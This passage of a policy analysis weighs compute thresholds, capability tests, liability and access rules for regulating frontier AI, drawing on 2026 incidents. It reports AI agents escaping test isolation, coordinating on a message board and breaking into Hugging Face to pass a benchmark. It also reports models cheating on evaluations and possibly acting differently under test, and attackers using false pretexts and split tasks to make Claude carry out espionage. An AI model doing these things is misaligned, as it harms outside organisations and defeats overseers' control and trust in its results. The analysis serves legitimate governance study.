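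Developers also have good commercial reasons to use these methods, so calling the methods loopholes can be misleading. A distilled model, for example, is cheaper to train and to run. A rule that raised every distilled model's compute total tenfold would cover many small, harmless models along with the few that inherited a dangerous ability.

Legislators have already tried to regulate models built from other models. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. New York's RAISE Act initially covered distilled models, but according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the March 2026 amendments removed them when the state adopted California's language.

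New York's change is less serious than it appears if the law mainly serves to give early warning. A capable teacher model has to exist before anyone can distil it, and it will often be above the threshold. Its developer can therefore discover and report a dangerous ability before cheaper copies spread. But early warning doesn't control the copies, whose developers may leave out the teacher's safeguards, and there is no warning if the teacher's developer is in a country without such a law.

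### How many models will cross each threshold

The number of large models is growing too. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and no known model had used more than 10^26. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first to pass 10^26.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 81 with more than 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These forecasts depend on companies continuing to fund larger training runs, but even if the number of models grew only half as fast, the 10^26 threshold would no longer identify only a handful of exceptional models.

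The burden of covering so many models depends on what the law requires. Under the EU's law, each model with systemic risk needs its own evaluation, and the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Under SB 53, a company that builds ten models can describe its approach to catastrophic risk in one framework, though it must still report on each new model. Maldonado objects that covering too many models imposes audits and paperwork on developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk. This objection is stronger against a duty to reduce risks than against a duty to notify a regulator, which might take a developer very little time.

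A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would stop covering some models that remain dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest that a law could set the threshold at the compute of the largest current model, or at a tenth of that, and Hooker's percentile would work in much the same way. Suppose the threshold rises fourfold a year, the rate at which Heim and Koessler say training compute has grown, while the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability falls sixfold a year. After two years, the threshold would be 16 times higher and the ability would take 36 times less compute. A new model could then match the dangerous ability of a model that was exactly at the original threshold, while using 576 times less compute than the new threshold.

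### One model with two test scores

If compute is an unreliable guide to ability, a law could instead apply to models that reach a certain score on a test, but a model's score can depend on the software that connects it to the test, called a harness. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. A law that applied to models scoring above 80% would have covered Astra only when it was tested with the second harness.

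ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but tests of hacking or biological skill also need a harness. The foundation considers the standard result the fair way to compare models from different companies. A regulator worried about misuse should probably give more weight to the higher score, since a capable attacker would also look for the harness that makes the model perform best. But testers can never be sure they have found the best set-up, so even a high score may underestimate what the model can do.

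The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Neither choice is obviously right for a legal trigger, because a model that gets around a test has not done the task but has shown a skill that might help it get around a security system.

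METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are long enough. Ho and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months. A benchmark written into a statute might therefore become useless faster than a compute threshold. Ho and colleagues combine many tests, which makes it easier to follow progress over a long period, but a combined score can hide the ability a law is meant to address. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one involving images. Regulators writing a law about cyberattacks would need the coding score rather than the combined one.

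A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce large differences in a model's answers, and that proving an ability is absent is difficult. As Ball and Ramakrishnan warned, developers would also have a reason not to search thoroughly, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test.

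### What a compute filter can still do

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is only an initial filter. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but it does not help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody will require tests of it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. GPT-5 is an exception, because it was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. But the case for thresholds can still hold if the first model with a new dangerous ability is above the threshold, even if it isn't the largest model ever trained. GPT-5 may still have exceeded 10^25 or even 10^26 operations.

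Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that abilities at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A compute threshold could therefore give governments some months to strengthen hospitals and power grids against a newly discovered method of attack, but it could not keep the ability within a small group of regulated companies. This evidence weakens the case for containing dangerous abilities by controlling large training runs much more than it weakens Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter.

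Defenders also point out that governments can update thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that laws allow regulators to replace the metric as well as change the number, which would be useful if inference became more important than training. Thresholds will still become outdated if governments don't use these powers, and so far they have made little use of them. The Commission has not changed its threshold, SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, and the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

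Ho and colleagues' combined scale might help officials decide when to act. In simulations, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also produced false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. That rate is far too high for changing the law automatically, but acceptable for prompting a regulator to review the evidence.

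### Putting capability into the definition

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 defined covered models by both compute and capability. It covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This definition would have adjusted automatically as algorithms improved. But developers would have had to guess how such a 2024 model would have scored, because no known model had used that much compute at the time. Legislators replaced the wording with a fixed compute threshold.

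Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that Congress assign the job of defining frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. It would consult companies, base the definition on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Leaving the details to specialists is sensible, since they could specify the harness, the amount of inference and how to treat cheating, and change these when a test stopped working. The consultation would need limits, because it can sometimes give companies too much influence, and each would benefit from a test that its own models didn't trigger.

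Maldonado wants the definition to cover models with dangerous abilities but also to remain limited to a relatively small number at the frontier, and these aims conflict. If 200 models could help a beginner make a biological weapon, a definition based on danger would include them all, while one based on the frontier would include perhaps ten. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which Maldonado cites as a precedent, is based on the frontier. Congress would have to tell the centre which aim comes first, because no test can determine that.

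A capability definition also comes too late for duties that begin during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, so capability tests probably cannot replace compute thresholds entirely. A more workable law would keep planned compute as the first trigger, use test results to decide on further safeguards, and let the regulator extend the rules to a smaller model that performs unusually well.

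The EU already has most of these elements, including the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission or its scientific panel first has to notice such a model, and a small developer may never have run the tests that would show what the model can do.

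## Whether rules at the point of use come in time

If thresholds and tests can both miss a dangerous model, a government could leave models unregulated and punish people who cause harm with them. This works if the threat of a lawsuit or prison makes people careful beforehand, or if courts can remedy the harm afterwards. Economists have studied when these conditions hold for car accidents, pollution and dangerous products, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

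### Liability and safety regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983), an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that determine whether a society should control a risk by making injurers pay for harm or by regulating them in advance. The factors are whether the government or private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for all the harm, whether they might never face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that society is broadly sensible in relying mainly on liability for typical accidents and on direct regulation for major hazards to health and the environment.

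Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, so it has an advantage when the company understands the risk better than officials do. A developer usually knows its model better than any regulator does, but it may know less than an intelligence agency about which groups want a biological weapon and what they still lack.

Liability also saves on enforcement. Shavell (2012) compares regulation with the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A regulator checks companies whether or not they have caused harm, while a court examines only those that have, so it can examine them in more detail. But each case is expensive. Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

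### A company that cannot pay

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's model will help someone cause $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million. The developer could remove the risk by spending $50 million on customer checks and monitoring, which is worthwhile for society. But if the developer has only $1 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that. It therefore expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so it can expect to save $40 million by skipping the precautions.

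Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. In this example, the developer would need more than $5 billion in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to make the precaution worth buying. Higher damages would make no difference, because the developer already stands to lose everything. Requiring proof of negligence would make no difference either. The developer could then avoid liability by taking the precaution, but it would spend $50 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million.

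Liability works much better for ordinary fraud. Suppose a broker's staff use a model to write sales messages, and there is a 5% chance that false claims in them will cost customers $2 million. Supervision that prevents this costs $20,000. The broker has $20 million in assets, and customers usually notice when their money is gone, so it expects to pay for any loss in full and buys the supervision. The same reasoning applies to an employer with a 10% chance of using a biased screening tool that costs applicants $1 million, as long as the applicants find out and sue.

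| Case | Expected loss | Cost of precaution | What the company expects to pay without it | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $1 billion, possible $10 billion disaster | $100 million | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| Broker with $20 million, misleading sales messages | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Employer with $20 million, biased hiring tool, victims always sue | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
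| Same employer, victims sue in one case out of ten | $100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |

The last row shows the effect of injurers escaping suit. The Institute for Law & AI points out that some harms are too small for any one victim to sue over, even if they add up to a large total. The standard remedy is to raise damages: if an injurer has to pay in only a fraction q of cases, a court can restore the incentive by awarding the harm divided by q. The employer would then owe $10 million instead of $1 million, which it can afford. A developer that victims could trace only half the time would owe $20 billion, twenty times its assets, so higher damages help with hiring bias but not with the disaster.

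The judgment-proof problem is worse if the user has to pay, as would usually happen under a16z's presumption of user liability. The firm also wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. A criminal with $10,000 in savings has almost nothing to fear from a claim for billions. Prison remains a threat, but probably a weak one to someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives under a friendly government.

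One of Shavell's ways to deal with injurers who can't pay is vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the injurer pay as well. The developer could be that party while it runs the model on its own servers, but this helps only up to the value of the developer's assets. a16z's guide accepts that special liability rules may be necessary where lives are at stake or damage could be society-wide, but a company worth $1 billion still couldn't pay $10 billion under stricter rules.

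A government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which would exclude many of the start-ups that a16z wants to protect. Or it could tax the expected harm. A company with $1 billion could pay a $100 million tax, but would instead spend $50 million on the precaution to avoid the tax. But officials would have to estimate the 1% chance, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable for this kind of decision.

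Safety rules need less precision than a tax, though a regulator that misjudges the risk will still require wasteful precautions or miss useful ones. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that either liability or regulation can be better, depending on how much the regulator knows and how often injurers escape paying for harm, and that using both generally helps. For frontier models, that supports combining some duties before release with liability afterwards.

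### How much a model adds

The example assumes that the model creates the whole 1% risk. Critics of capability rules reply that the relevant figure is marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. If an attacker could cause the same disaster without the model, restricting the model would not prevent the disaster.

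Suppose a disaster that would do $10 billion in harm has a 1% chance of happening without the AI model. If the model multiplies that chance by 1.4, it adds 0.4 percentage points, or $40 million in expected harm, so a $50 million precaution isn't worth buying. If the model multiplies the chance by 2.6, it adds $160 million in expected harm, and the precaution is well worth buying. These multipliers are the central estimate and the upper bound from the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory skills. Success in a laboratory task is not the same as the chance of an attack, but the calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle with the available evidence.

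In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these made up the main test: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

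Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%), so the difference means very little. The statistical range for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to increasing it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

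Other results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, against 55% for the other group, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

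The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weak evidence that the models made no difference, and even weaker evidence about newer models or better-trained users. Participants could use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. Someone with a biology degree might also notice a wrong answer that a beginner would follow. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

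Results from written tests are more alarming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues found that models with strong scores on similar tests did not help novices much in a real laboratory. In September 2026, WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had added safeguards to its latest models. This suggests that some people are trying to use models to develop such weapons, but not that they would have succeeded.

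### Attacks on computer networks

In cybersecurity, a model can do much of the work itself, so a user's lack of practical skill matters less. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

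The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The security firm in the running example could honestly make many of the same requests, so the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often lacks the context to determine what its output is for. But Anthropic could see activity across whole accounts, and it eventually detected the attack from its scale. The company banned accounts over the next ten days as it found them. This control at the point of use limited the damage, but it came too late for the organisations that the group had already broken into.

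The campaign shows that models can save attackers a great deal of labour, but not how much this group would have achieved without Claude, because there was nothing to compare it with and state-backed hackers are often skilled already. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. All of this comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and uses the same report to argue that defenders need it.

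A later Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to modify the malware until it went undetected. The group also copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Even if a court ordered compensation for the theft, that would not make the records secret again.

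Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. It found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, its most capable. That may mean the safeguards on those models work, or only that its weaker models were good enough for the attackers.

AISI's tests isolate the model's own ability better than these cases do. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step network attacks from start to finish. AISI also uses 95 narrower tasks at four levels of difficulty. It had already seen a jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

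A completed simulation shows that a model can link the steps of an attack, but not how many people would use the model that way or how often a real company's staff would notice and stop them. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-5.5's result probably understates what the best models can now do. The evidence that models add to the danger is considerably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although the worst biological attack could kill far more people.

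### After the weights are public

A developer that runs its own model can cut off a user who misuses it. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. But once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't cut them off, and the law can apply only to the people who use the copies and the businesses that supply those people. Vicarious liability also loses much of its purpose, because the developer could last control the risk when it decided to publish the weights.

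How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's trends report, using outside data, puts the general gap at four to eight months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the open models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards.

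A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that the gap is larger on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a benchmark that uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Both findings about the gap can be true, because a model can match last winter's best on typical tasks and still fail at tasks that only the newest models can do.

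Supporters of capability rules want to act before release because a shorter lag makes early warning from the first developer more urgent. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that is itself dangerous, the last chance for any rule to work is before publication.

Supporters of use rules, by contrast, argue that restricting a closed model delays attackers only for the months it takes an open model to catch up, while honest customers lose a useful tool in the meantime. They add that a California rule has little effect on a developer in China that publishes its model weights worldwide.

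Both arguments are partly right, because they are about different duties. A few months' warning is useful when fixing a known flaw can take days or weeks. But a permanent licensing system could keep criminals from getting an ability only if it also covered open models and most of the countries that produce them.

### Checks between the model and the harm

Rules on use can take effect before anyone is harmed. An attacker usually needs something besides a model, and a government can require whoever supplies it to screen the customer or the request first. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and ask who the customer is. Banks can delay suspicious payments. Cloud companies can verify the identity of people who rent large amounts of computing power. The Institute for Law & AI notes that President Biden's executive order, since revoked, included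 this measure.

These checks have an important advantage over rules on models because they work whichever model the attacker used, even a downloaded one, and also work if the attacker used none. DNA screening also applies at a stage that the biology trial left out, since Hong and colleagues gave participants a stocked laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and might fail at that stage even with perfect instructions.

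But if most DNA suppliers screen their orders and one doesn't, a careful attacker will look for that one. Identity checks can also miss attackers. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account holder was genuine, so checking its identity when it opened the account would not have helped. Checks on payments can make fraud and extortion less profitable, but they do little to stop spies, who want information instead of money.

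Requiring such checks also goes beyond punishing misuse. A DNA supplier that had done nothing wrong would have to screen thousands of harmless orders, much as a developer under a capability rule has to test a model that may turn out to be harmless. Anyone who supports these checks accepts that some harms justify duties in advance, and the remaining dispute is over which companies should have them.

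For biological weapons, there is a good case for placing some of those duties on suppliers, because an attacker has to obtain physical materials from someone. An attack on a hospital's network may need only a computer and an internet connection. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own machines and wants to cause damage rather than collect a ransom, there may be no supplier, bank or account that a rule could cover. Only the hospital's own security is then left to prevent the harm.

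## Which approach fits an AI whose intentions are unknown

The threat of punishment can make people careful only if they choose whether to take a risk. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations although no user or developer had asked them to. To prevent such incidents, a legislature needs a trigger for regulation that works without reliable information about what an AI system will try to do.

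### Capability and intent in threat assessment

Military analysts have long faced a similar problem with rival states. The political scientist J. David Singer expressed it as a formula in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958):

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplies the two estimates, so a country with a large army and no wish to attack poses little threat, as does a hostile country without weapons. If intent runs from 0 (no wish to attack) to 1 (certain to attack), the threat can never be greater than the capability. An analyst who knows a rival's capability can therefore work out the worst case without knowing its intent. This is the reason for the common advice to plan for what an adversary can do when its intent is unknown. Analysts can also count ships and tanks, which take years to build, whereas a government's intent can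 change in a day.

In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis similarly separates the harm an adversary can inflict from the perceived probability that it will. He thinks people generally find it easier to judge what counts as harm than whether an adversary will carry out a threat. But intent still matters. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states assess each other's intentions, notes that the twentieth century might have gone very differently if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's aims in the 1930s.

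For an AI system, propensity can take the place of intent in the formula, so legislators don't have to decide whether a model has intentions. Unlike a military analyst studying a rival state, a developer can run the same model thousands of times, record what happens, and change the model's propensities through training. Worst-case planning may also lead a rival state to build more weapons, whereas requiring a developer to file a report doesn't make its model more dangerous. The main drawback of planning based on capability is therefore the burden on developers of harmless models.

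Access matters more for an AI system than for a state, because a model can act only through the tools and connections that people give it or that it manages to obtain. A rough version of the formula for AI would be:

expected incidents = number of runs × propensity × chance of success

An agent's chance of escaping its test environment when it tries depends on both its capability and its access. Suppose it tries in one run out of 1,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The developer can then expect one escape in 10,000 runs. If nobody knows how often the agent will try, the expected number of escapes in 10,000 runs could be anywhere from zero to 1,000. The developer can still lower that upper limit by making escape harder.

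### What five triggers require a regulator to know

| Trigger | What a regulator must know about the AI's aims | When it applies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Nothing | From the planning of the training run | It misses dangerous models trained with less compute and covers many harmless ones |
| Tested capability | Nothing, provided the model shows its full ability | Once there is a model to test | Testers fail to bring out an ability, or the model performs below its ability |
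| Intended purpose | That the system will keep to the purpose its provider states | Usually when a provider sells the system or puts it into service | The system acts outside its purpose, or does harm before it has a stated purpose |
| Access rule | Nothing | Whenever the system runs, including during tests | The barriers have flaws, or a permitted connection leads to a forbidden one |
| Liability for outcomes | Nothing beforehand; a court may later ask what the company knew | After the harm | The harm is irreversible, the company cannot pay, or nobody can prove fault |

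A rule based on intended purpose relies on the aims of a person or company and assumes that the system will follow them. That assumption is reasonable for software that only scores job applications, but much weaker for an agent that plans its own steps. Like end-use controls in export law, such a rule depends on an identifiable user whose purpose others can discover. If an agent picks up a new goal halfway through a task, its provider could not have declared that goal.

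Access rules also concern deployment context, but they don't depend on this assumption. In the running example, a purpose rule depends on whether the employer's tool is for recruitment, while an access rule depends on whether the tool can send emails, open payroll records or reach the internet. If the tool changed someone's salary, its intended purpose would still be recruitment, but a limit on its permissions could have prevented the change.

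Supporters of use-based regulation and supporters of capability triggers both have reasons to limit what an AI system can access. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety in isolation, favour giving programs only the access they need. A law that requires developers to contain dangerous models would also limit access, but the model's capability would trigger the limits. Regulation by capability and regulation by deployment context are therefore not simple opposites.

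The burden of an access rule would also vary sensibly between the systems in the example. A homework helper with only a chat window has little access to restrict. The security firm's tool has to reach its clients' networks, so the firm would need to list those networks and keep the tool within them. The developer's research agents might need the strictest limits, because they can run new code and launch other agents.

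### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these triggers took place in July 2026, before the main model involved had any customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI used only internally caused most of the trouble. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also tested. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, to find out what they could do.

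OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, exchanged information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

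Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July. The agents had obtained limited private data and credentials for some of Hugging Face's systems. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

The agents seem to have been looking for ways to pass the test. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the required answer, but their written reasoning showed that they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

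Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as somewhat cautious. But the lack of malice did not protect Hugging Face from the attack. In its reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution, while other agents called the activity unethical and withdrew. Behaviour therefore varied between runs of the same tests, which makes it hard to summarise the whole group's propensity in a single statement.

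A purpose rule would have done little here. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability to choose suitable safeguards, which a regulator would normally want developers to do. A rule triggered by test results would also have taken effect too late, because the harm occurred during a test of the ability in question, though regulators could have used earlier models' results to predict the danger. A compute threshold could have applied during training, and an access rule could have applied to the test.

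### Other incidents before release

Other companies and agencies had similar problems in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their testing environments, while Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report says the evaluations were misconfigured. These descriptions suggest different remedies. If a model defeats a barrier, developers need better barriers, but if staff leave a connection open by mistake, someone needs to check the set-up before each test.

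The Australian case is less clear. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. An unexpected interaction may be harmless, so these reports do not show that every case was a break-in.

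OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is self-reported and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. It is also hard to compare with other developers' figures, because a company that looks harder for such incidents will find more. Still, it suggests that a law that applies only after a product reaches customers would miss much of what can go wrong.

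### Whose intent the law would look to

The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* describes OpenAI's system as having committed what might be a string of white-collar felonies "if it were human". Computer crime laws generally punish a person who knowingly or intentionally enters a computer without permission. An AI agent is not a legal person, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to show that either the agents or the staff had the required intent.

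California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead focused on what OpenAI knew when he sued the company on 16 November. He accused it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight or safety procedures. A court can consider that claim without deciding what the agents intended.

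The public nuisance claim requires weighing harms against benefits. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could hurt companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. This framing is sensible because testing does have value, and a developer that never tested its models for hacking ability would know less about the danger. The dispute is mainly over whether OpenAI could have obtained the same information more safely.

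In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over misalignment, a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This somewhat weakens the claim that OpenAI was unusually reckless. But if every laboratory knew that its models might misbehave, the danger was also easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

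The lawsuit also shows the limits of liability. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found two defendants responsible for 80 incidents and counted each incident as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more. It would resemble regulation, but a judge would write it after the incident and it would bind only one company.

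A group of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI describes the main model as internal only. The difference could matter in court because some duties begin when a developer makes a model available to others.

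### What SB 53 required

California already had a law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law required OpenAI, as a large frontier developer, to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. According to California Legislature documents, those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had mentioned the danger.

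SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

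Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind of incident is the closest match because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But getting around a control does not always involve deception, and the state would also have to show that catastrophic risk had increased. Mission Local reports that state officials did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under SB 53, and that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

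The compute threshold probably did not cause this gap. SB 53 applied to OpenAI, but its reporting duty covered mainly injuries and very large risks. New York's legislators had considered a broader duty. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) explains that New York's bill then covered potential harm, whereas California required physical harm before a developer had to report certain hacking incidents. A duty to report near misses would have given California a reason to ask about OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face, if OpenAI had recognised the early signs as serious.

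According to Engadget, OpenAI now wants SB 53 amended to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. The proposal would combine the law's existing capability trigger with something close to an access rule. OpenAI has experience of the problem, but it also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because competitors would have to bear costs it has already accepted.

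### Capability as the warning, or containment as the cause

One reading of the July break-in is that the models' capability was the warning sign. OpenAI says its models are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless there are sufficient safeguards. A much weaker model in the same environment might have made the same attempts and failed. OpenAI has also found that more capable models cheat on tasks in more complex ways. On this reading, a regulator that knew how well the models could hack would have had enough reason to require strong precautions, even if it knew nothing about their aims.

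The other reading is that OpenAI failed to contain models it already knew to be capable. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Early signs support at least part of his criticism. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of this, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

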